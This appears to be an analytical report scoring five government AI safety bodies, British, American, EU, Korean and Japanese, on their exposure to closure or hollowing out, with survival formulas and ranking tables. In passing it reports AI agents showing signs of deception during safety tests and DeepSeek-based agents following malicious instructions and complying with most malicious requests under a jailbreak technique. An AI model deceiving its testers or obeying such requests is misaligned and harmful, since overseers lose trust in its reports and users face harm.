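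In the learning model, a visible loss like this should count against an agency. Yet the Treasury announced £120 million more for the institute in October, perhaps because the institute reported the incident itself and the press mostly blamed the models. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, presented the episode as a finding about AI systems that are hard to control, though the testers had chosen to connect the systems to the internet. A second incident would probably get a harsher reception.

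The institute's political standing rose sharply at the end of November. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed that this was uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows the Labour prime minister crediting his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding the institute and calling it "a global asset". Prime ministers rarely praise a rival's creation so openly, and this is the clearest sign of cross-party support for any of the five institutes.

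It also changes the institute's role. When the government published the trends report in 2025, it stressed that the report was not meant to recommend policy. Now, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Burnham wants major safeguards in place before he hosts the next G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. If that campaign fails or becomes unpopular, some of the blame could fall on the advisers whose letter he read out.

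Some observers already doubt that the institute has the right powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked in October whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. Such critics usually want a stronger institute, so their criticism is no great threat to its survival. It is less clear how parties that have not governed since 2023, such as Reform UK, would treat it.

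### Washington

The US center published its most influential work, a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones, in September 2025. NIST reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common technique for getting around safety rules, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance, and some developers of open models dismissed the report as political. The results may well be sound, but an evaluator loses some credibility when a minister uses its tests to promote one country's products.

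The center then stopped publishing most of its evaluations. On 30 June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been directed to stop. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office, contains the full letter. Budd noted that the reports followed an executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

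Budd asked the administration to let the center work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible", but he did not object to the classified process. He argued that other researchers can build on open findings, called the center's experts a "trusted resource" for American developers, and cited the DeepSeek work as help for businesses choosing a model. ABC News dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, so Budd's request was early.

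The center has still posted some work on Chinese models, but independent public information about American models, which most Americans use, has mostly disappeared. A reader who sees only unfavourable results about foreign models can't tell whether the American ones did better or whether the center tested them at all.

The center's reputation also suffers because it is no longer unique. If the NSA runs the classified tests, the center needs another reason to exist. Public evaluation was the obvious one, because the NSA rarely publishes such work. Pinchot's bureau mailed out more than nine million circulars a year to build its following. An agency that cannot publish has no comparable way to win over people outside government, however good its staff are.

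Critics also worry that officials could soften the findings before anyone else sees them. Burke contrasts the center with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told her that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should set policy on such powerful technology. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result. But the suspicion is hard to dispel, because the center reports informally to the White House and outsiders can no longer compare its conclusions with its data.

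The center still has supporters from both parties in Congress. In Carpenter's accounts, a broad coalition like this let a bureau defy its opponents. Despite this support, the center had not fully resumed publishing by November, more than four months after Budd's letter. It has a better reputation with Congress than with the administration, which runs it and controls what it publishes.

### Brussels

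The EU AI Office is best known for the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which appeared in July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the AI Act. The office organised the process, and independent experts wrote the code with comments from nearly a thousand participants. Twenty-six companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

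Some companies complained that the code went beyond the law, while organisations of authors and publishers complained that its copyright chapter protected them too little. Both criticised the rules and seldom accused the office of incompetence or bias. Developers also have a reason to take the code seriously, because following it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the act.

The office's record as an enforcer is too short to judge. The Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith until August 2026 while they adapted, and it has had the power to fine developers for only four months. One of its most prominent early chatbot cases, opened in January 2026 over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, used the Digital Services Act instead of the AI Act. Fines will test the office's reputation for fairness in a way that drafting did not, especially if most of them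 fall on American companies.

Few people outside Brussels distinguish the office from its host, the Commission, so the Commission receives most of the praise for the code and most of the anger about regulation. The office has published little technical work under its own name, and specialists who admire its staff would have trouble naming a study that only the office could have done.

### Seoul and Tokyo

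The Korean and Japanese institutes have published useful work that few people outside the field have noticed. Japan's guides to evaluation and red-teaming are available in English, and the institute revised them in 2025. It has since released open-source software for running evaluations. The guides are general, though, and a company can follow them without dealing with the institute.

Both institutes took part in a 2025 exercise, coordinated by Singapore, in which members of the international network tested two open models in ten languages, including Japanese and Korean. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The two institutes could become hard to replace in multilingual testing because the British and American testers work mainly in English, but for now the network gets most of the credit.

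South Korea's institute also helped with the science ministry's first safety evaluation of a domestic model, Kakao's Kanana, at the end of 2025. The ministry reported that Kanana was safer than foreign models of similar size. That may be right, but the ministry promotes the Korean AI industry, so outsiders would find the institute's work more convincing if it also published an unfavourable result about a Korean company.

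Neither the Korean nor the Japanese institute has become a subject of party conflict. The Korean press often quotes its institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, as an expert on AI safety, which makes the institute more visible but is little evidence of how readers rate its tests. Japanese coverage in December 2025 concentrated on the plan to enlarge the institute, using its British counterpart as the benchmark. This coverage is friendly, but it is more about what the institute might become than what it has done. A minister who wanted to merge either institute into its host would therefore face little public protest.

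### Scores for reputation

An institute scores 0 if independent audiences with different politics rely on its published work, 1 if experts do, 2 if its output is little known, and 3 if its output has stopped or people dispute its integrity.

| Institute | Published work, 2025 and 2026 | Public standing | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Trends report, model evaluations, monitoring study, Inspect software | Praise from a Labour prime minister for a Conservative creation; foreign institutes use its tools | 0 |
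| US center | DeepSeek and other evaluations, then a halt on most work from mid-2026 | Support from both parties in Congress; doubts about its independence | 3 |
| EU AI Office | Code of practice, guidelines for developers | Developers and specialists use the code; industry and rights holders criticise it | 1 |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | Evaluation data sets, joint tests, evaluation of Kanana | Known mainly to specialists | 2 |
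| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Guides, joint tests, evaluation software | Known mainly to specialists and ministries | 2 |

The British score could be 1, because the prime minister who praised the institute also controls it, and the institute could lose much of its standing after a serious testing accident. Japan's could also be 1 if more companies use its guides than the public record shows. The American score depends on a decision that the administration could reverse in a day. If the center resumed publishing on American as well as foreign models, its score would soon fall to 1, though outside experts might take longer to trust the results.

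## Combining the scores

Each institute has six exposure scores, one for each predictor. The table shows two totals of these scores, and a higher total means more exposure. The plain sum counts every predictor equally and has a maximum of 18. The last column counts the legal score three times and has a maximum of 24.

| Institute | Change of government | Legal basis | Budget | Clientele | Security mission | Reputation | Plain sum | Legal basis tripled |
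|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 (1st) | 19 (1st) |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 (2nd) | 14 (joint 3rd) |
| Japanese AI Safety Institute | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 (3rd) | 15 (2nd) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 (4th) | 14 (joint 3rd) |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 (5th) | 7 (5th) |

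The US center is the most exposed and the EU AI Office the least in both rankings, so the extra weight changes only the middle three places. It moves the Japanese institute above the Korean one and raises the UK institute, which has no statute, from a clear fourth place to level with Korea's.

### How much the order depends on the weights

Legal basis gets the extra weight because its estimates are the firmest. In the hazard model in Lewis's 2004 study, a founding statute cuts an agency's hazard rate by 46% and regulatory powers cut it by 55%. A regulator with a statute therefore has about a quarter of the hazard rate of an agency with neither. The evidence on the other columns is weaker, except on changes of government, which have about as large an effect in the American data. That effect does not appear consistently in other countries, where four of the five institutes are.

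The weight of three on legal basis is arbitrary. With a weight of two, Korea and Japan tie for second place. With a weight of four, the UK ties with Japan, and with any higher weight the UK is second. The US center always stays five points above the UK institute because both score 3 on legal basis, so changing the weight affects them equally.

A British statute protects an agency less than an American one does, so a very heavy weight on statute is harder to justify for the UK than for the US. That is a reason to trust the UK's fourth place more than its possible second place.

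There is also a case for adding up only the first two columns, which cover the predictors with large American estimates. The US center would score 6, the UK institute 5, the Korean and Japanese institutes 3 each, and the EU AI Office 1. The UK's better position in the plain sum comes entirely from its money, supporters, security partners and reputation, which have much less research behind them.

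Korea's second place is fragile too, because it depends on the security column, where Korea scores 3 and the evidence is thinnest. Without that column, Korea and Japan tie at 9, behind the US center's 12.

Several individual scores could also reasonably be a point higher or lower. If all of these changed, the Korean institute would lose a point for security and another for change of government, the Japanese one would lose a point for reputation, the US center for legal basis and the EU AI Office for budget. The UK would gain a point for reputation and the EU for legal basis. The plain sums would then be 12 for the US center, 10 each for Korea and Japan, 9 for the UK and 7 for the EU. The order would barely change, but only three points would separate the top four. If the legal score were then tripled, the UK would be second, one point behind the US center.

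The scores probably support three groups, with the US center at the top, the EU AI Office at the bottom, and the other three in between in no reliable order. The research couldn't support a much finer ranking, because Greasley and Hanretty's model put only 68% of pairs of British bodies in the right order.

### What the American data imply for a three-year-old agency

A ranking gives no idea of how large the risks are. Lewis's formula for an agency's lifetime can turn the legal column into rough odds. According to the formula, the chance that an agency lasts at least t years is

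S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (the usual bell curve) that lies below z. As in the earlier formula, σ is 1.39, and μ is 2.26, plus 0.49 for a statute and 0.94 for regulatory powers.

The five institutes are two or three years old, so the useful figure is the chance that an agency that has reached age three will also reach age eight, which is S(8) divided by S(3). For an agency with no statute and no regulatory powers, (ln 3 − 2.26)/1.39 is −0.84. About 20% of the bell curve lies below that point, so 80% of such agencies reach age three. The same calculation for age eight gives −0.13, so 55% reach that age. An agency of this kind that has reached age three therefore has a 69% chance (55% divided by 80%) of reaching age eight.

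| Type of agency | μ | Reaches age three | Reaches age eight | Reaches eight, having reached three | Closest institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statute, not a regulator | 2.26 | 80% | 55% | 69% | UK, US, Japan |
| Statute, not a regulator | 2.75 | 88% | 69% | 78% | Korea, in part |
| Statute and regulator | 3.69 | 97% | 88% | 90% | EU |

These figures give a closure risk of about 7% a year in the top row, 5% in the middle row and 2% in the bottom row.

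The British, American and Japanese institutes belong in the top row. The Korean institute falls between the top two rows because the law permits it but does not require it. The EU AI Office is closest to the bottom row, though the law protects its task more than the office itself.

If the American pattern held exactly and each institute's fate were independent of the others, the expected number of closures over the next five years would be about 1.3, and the chance that all five survived would be about 22%. If their fates depended partly on a shared cause, such as the general level of interest in AI safety, all five surviving and several closing together would both be more likely.

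These figures are not forecasts, because the data are old, cover only American agencies, and leave out research bodies, which most of the institutes are. The statistical margin is wide even for the agencies the data cover. The 95% range on the statute coefficient is about 0.14 to 0.84, so the 78% in the middle row could be anywhere from 72% to 83%.

The definition of an ending affects the survival estimates at least as much as the legal basis does. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues recorded 1.5 endings per 100 agency-years, which implies that about 93% of agencies survive any five years. Greasley and Hanretty, who counted mergers and some renamings, recorded 7.4, which implies 68%. That 25-point gap is larger than the 21-point gap between the top and bottom rows of the table.

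The formula also leaves out politics after an agency's founding, which is why it gives the US center and the UK institute the same 69%. Lewis's 2004 hazard model includes later politics. In it, a president of the other party multiplies the hazard rate by 1.65 and unified government by 1.60, or 2.6 together, somewhat lower than the 3.3 from his 2002 study. The separate effect of Republican presidents, which had raised the center's ratio to 4.8, disappears in the 2004 model, so 4.8 is probably too high.

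Multiplying the center's 7% a year by 2.6 would give about 19%, but that would count some of the danger twice, because the 7% already reflects the usual mix of friendly and hostile governments in Lewis's data. If the American data apply at all, the center's true figure is between 7% and 19% a year while its present exposure lasts.

### Testing the scores against 2025 and 2026

Events that helped to produce the present scores are not a fair test of them. For example, an institute gets a 3 for reputation if its output has stopped, and the US center's output stopped in 2026. Without the reputation column, the center ties with the Korean institute at 10 in the plain sum. A fairer test would use scores based only on what an observer knew before those events.

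In January 2025, as Donald Trump took office, the US center would have scored about 12. The new president had campaigned against Biden's AI policy (3). The center had no statute (3), a small earmark (2), supporters who had lobbied in public (1) and a new taskforce with the security agencies (1), and few people outside the field knew its work yet (2). That total is high, and it already included two of the three worst scores that any institute has today, those for change of government and legal basis.

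The government did not close the center, but Lewis's ratios had already made survival more likely than closure. The scores better explain how the center was hollowed out, because a hostile president's complete legal control over the agency made the turnover of directors and the halt in publishing possible.

The scores would not have shown when the center would be damaged. It suffered fairly little harm in its first year under Trump, and most of the damage came after April 2026. The scores for clientele and security would also have been falsely reassuring, because neither the companies that lobbied for the center nor its partners in the security agencies kept its evaluations public.

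In January 2025, this scoring would have raised a false alarm about the Korean institute, giving it about 13, slightly above the US center. The institute was two months old, the National Assembly had just impeached the president whose government had opened it, and the AI law was not yet in force. Since then, the institute has gained a legal basis and met no hostility from the new governing party. An observer could have used the parties' own statements to distinguish the two cases, so it would make sense to widen the gap between the two institutes in the change-of-government column.

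The UK institute is best scored as of June 2026, just before Andy Burnham became prime minister. It had come through one change of governing party unharmed (1). It had no statute (3), and its clients had not yet lobbied for it (2). It had good security partners (1) and a solid reputation among specialists (1). Its budget would have scored 1, or 3 if the planned cut counted as a falling budget. The total of 9 or 11 would have put it in the middle.

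That turned out about right for the institute itself, which survived, moved and received more money. But the scores did not reflect the risk to its department, which was about to disappear, because no column measures how safe the host body is. The UK would probably have scored worst of the five in such a column, since the other four hosts would be harder to abolish than DSIT was.

The interruption of access to American models in September is a second, partial miss. The institute's 3 for legal basis was a sign of the weakness, but no score indicated that the threat would come from Washington instead of from a British minister or a company.

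These cases provide almost no evidence about whether the scores predict closure, because none of the five institutes has closed. The scores would have identified the one institute that was badly hollowed out, but another institute would have ranked just as high without being badly hollowed out. Five cases over two years are far too few to show whether a better scoring system would have done better.

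### Closure and hollowing out give different orders

For closure, the ranking with the legal score tripled is the better guide, because that is the outcome the American estimates describe. For hollowing out, a statute matters much less, as the cuts at the Department of Education showed, and a security mission may even be harmful. Leaving both columns out gives a total of 12 at most, and a different order:

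| Institute | Change of government, budget, clientele and reputation | Place for hollowing out | Place for closure, legal basis tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | 9 | 1st | 1st |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | 8 | 2nd | Joint 3rd |
| Japanese AI Safety Institute | 7 | 3rd | 2nd |
| EU AI Office | 5 | 4th | 5th |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 | 5th | Joint 3rd |

The UK institute's scores differ the most. It would be easy to close, but it has the money, staff and public standing to keep working as long as it stays open. The EU AI Office is in the opposite position, since the Commission could leave the office's posts empty far more easily than it could end the office's task.

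The EU's 5 is probably too low. When the office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The UK institute has roughly three times as many technical staff and no enforcement to do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The office has not lost this capacity, so it is not strictly hollowed out, but it has so few specialists that losing a handful would put it in trouble. Third place, level with Japan, seems fairer.

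The UK's last place needs a large qualification because, although a slow decline looks unlikely, another request from the White House could suddenly cut off the institute's access to unreleased models, as happened in September.

### The weakest point of each institute

The table gives a verdict on each institute, the single change that would help it most, and its unweighted total score before and after that change. In the other ranking, legal basis counts three times, so changing it would raise an institute's score more.

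| Institute | Risk of closure | Risk of hollowing out | Weakest point | Most useful change | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Highest of the five | Already under way | No statute under a hostile government | A permanent statute with specific duties | 13 to 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Moderate | Low, unless it loses access to models | No statute and no power to demand models | An act that imposes duties and grants access powers | 8 to 5 |
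| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Moderate | Moderate | No legal duty to exist | A clause in the AI law | 11 to 9 |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | Moderate | Moderate to high | Little outside support or public profile | A duty to operate the institute in Article 12 | 12 to 11 |
| EU AI Office | Low | Moderate | Few specialists, no income of its own | A supervision fee or protected budget | 7 to 5 |

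The US center has three scores of 3, but Congress can directly change only the legal one. A permanent statute with specific duties would lower that score to 0 and the center's weighted total from 19 to 10. Its plain sum would still be higher than all but Korea's and Japan's.

An agency's chance of survival depends heavily on the details of its law. In Lewis's formula, a three-year-old agency with a statute has a 78% chance of reaching eight. Giving its head a fixed term raises that to 84%, though this effect is only weakly significant. Coding the agency as temporary lowers the chance to 51%, below the 69% for an agency with no statute. The House bill has an expiry date and no fixed term for the director. The 51% is too low for a law that Congress could renew, but it shows why the center's supporters should care about the expiry date. A duty to publish evaluations would affect the score less,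 but it would probably do more to make the center useful.

The center's more immediate problem may be that the administration is asking other bodies about AI risk. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities. President Trump has also commissioned a report on the risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News. Either group could recommend giving the center a larger role or moving its testing to an intelligence agency or the Energy Department.

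The London institute's legal score is far out of line with the rest. Parliament could lower it from 3 to 0 by passing an act that gave the institute a duty to test models and the power to demand access to them. That would cut the weighted total from 14 to 5, the lowest of the five institutes. The idea has some support. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the British approach. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. According to the transcript published by Byrne, one of the four principles Burnham set out that month is independent verification, possibly with outside experts working inside the AI companies.

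Such an act might not have prevented the September interruption, because American developers would have faced contradictory demands from two governments and might well have obeyed their own. Parliament might also give the powers to a new regulator, which might then want its own testers. The institute would be safer if the act named it.

The institute's present safety depends heavily on Burnham, who based his campaign for international rules partly on its directors' warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Few agencies of its size get such attention from a prime minister. But a successor might see the institute as Burnham's project, even though a Conservative founded it. An act passed while all three of those parties are friendly would protect the institute more than another year of prime ministerial praise. Jade Leung's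 departure as chief technology officer is a weak warning sign. She stepped back for personal reasons and stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office, and she now also advises the AI Taskforce on security.

Japan's institute has no outstanding weakness. It scores 2 in five columns and 1 in the other, mostly because little can go visibly wrong with a small body that several ministries direct and few outsiders know. A clause in the AI law requiring the government to maintain the institute would lower its legal score from 2 to 0 and its weighted total from 15 to 9. The planned increase in staff would probably matter more for the quality of its work, but adding staff on loan from other employers would not give it its own budget. Its guides and evaluation software do not need early access to American models, so it is less exposed than the UK institute to a decision in Washington.

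Korea's most useful change would be to replace "may operate" with "shall operate" in Article 12, because the evidence on statutes is much stronger than the evidence on security partnerships. The amendment does better on the weighted total, which would fall from 14 to 11, but it would lower the plain sum by only one point. A formal partnership with a security agency does better on the plain sum, which would fall from 12 to 10 as Korea's worst score dropped from 3 to 1. The amendment would also be a small change to a law that the National Assembly passed almost unanimously.

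Neither change would deal with the institute's main problem, which is that its host could shrink it without anyone outside noticing. A published budget for the institute within ETRI would help, and so would a regular report on Korean models that people abroad wanted to read. Until then, the institute is probably more likely to be hollowed out than closed.

The EU AI Office has a good legal position, and recent events support that. Although the European Parliament adopted changes to the AI Act in June 2026, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers them more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly bought itself time. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

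The EU office's highest scores are 2 for budget and 2 for security. It can do little to lower the security score because of limits in the EU treaties. A yearly fee on the largest developers could lower the budget score to 0. Developers would probably object, but the office depends on their goodwill much less than the other four institutes do because it has legal powers. A more realistic option is to protect money for its specialists in the negotiations over the EU's next seven-year budget, which would lower the budget score to 1.
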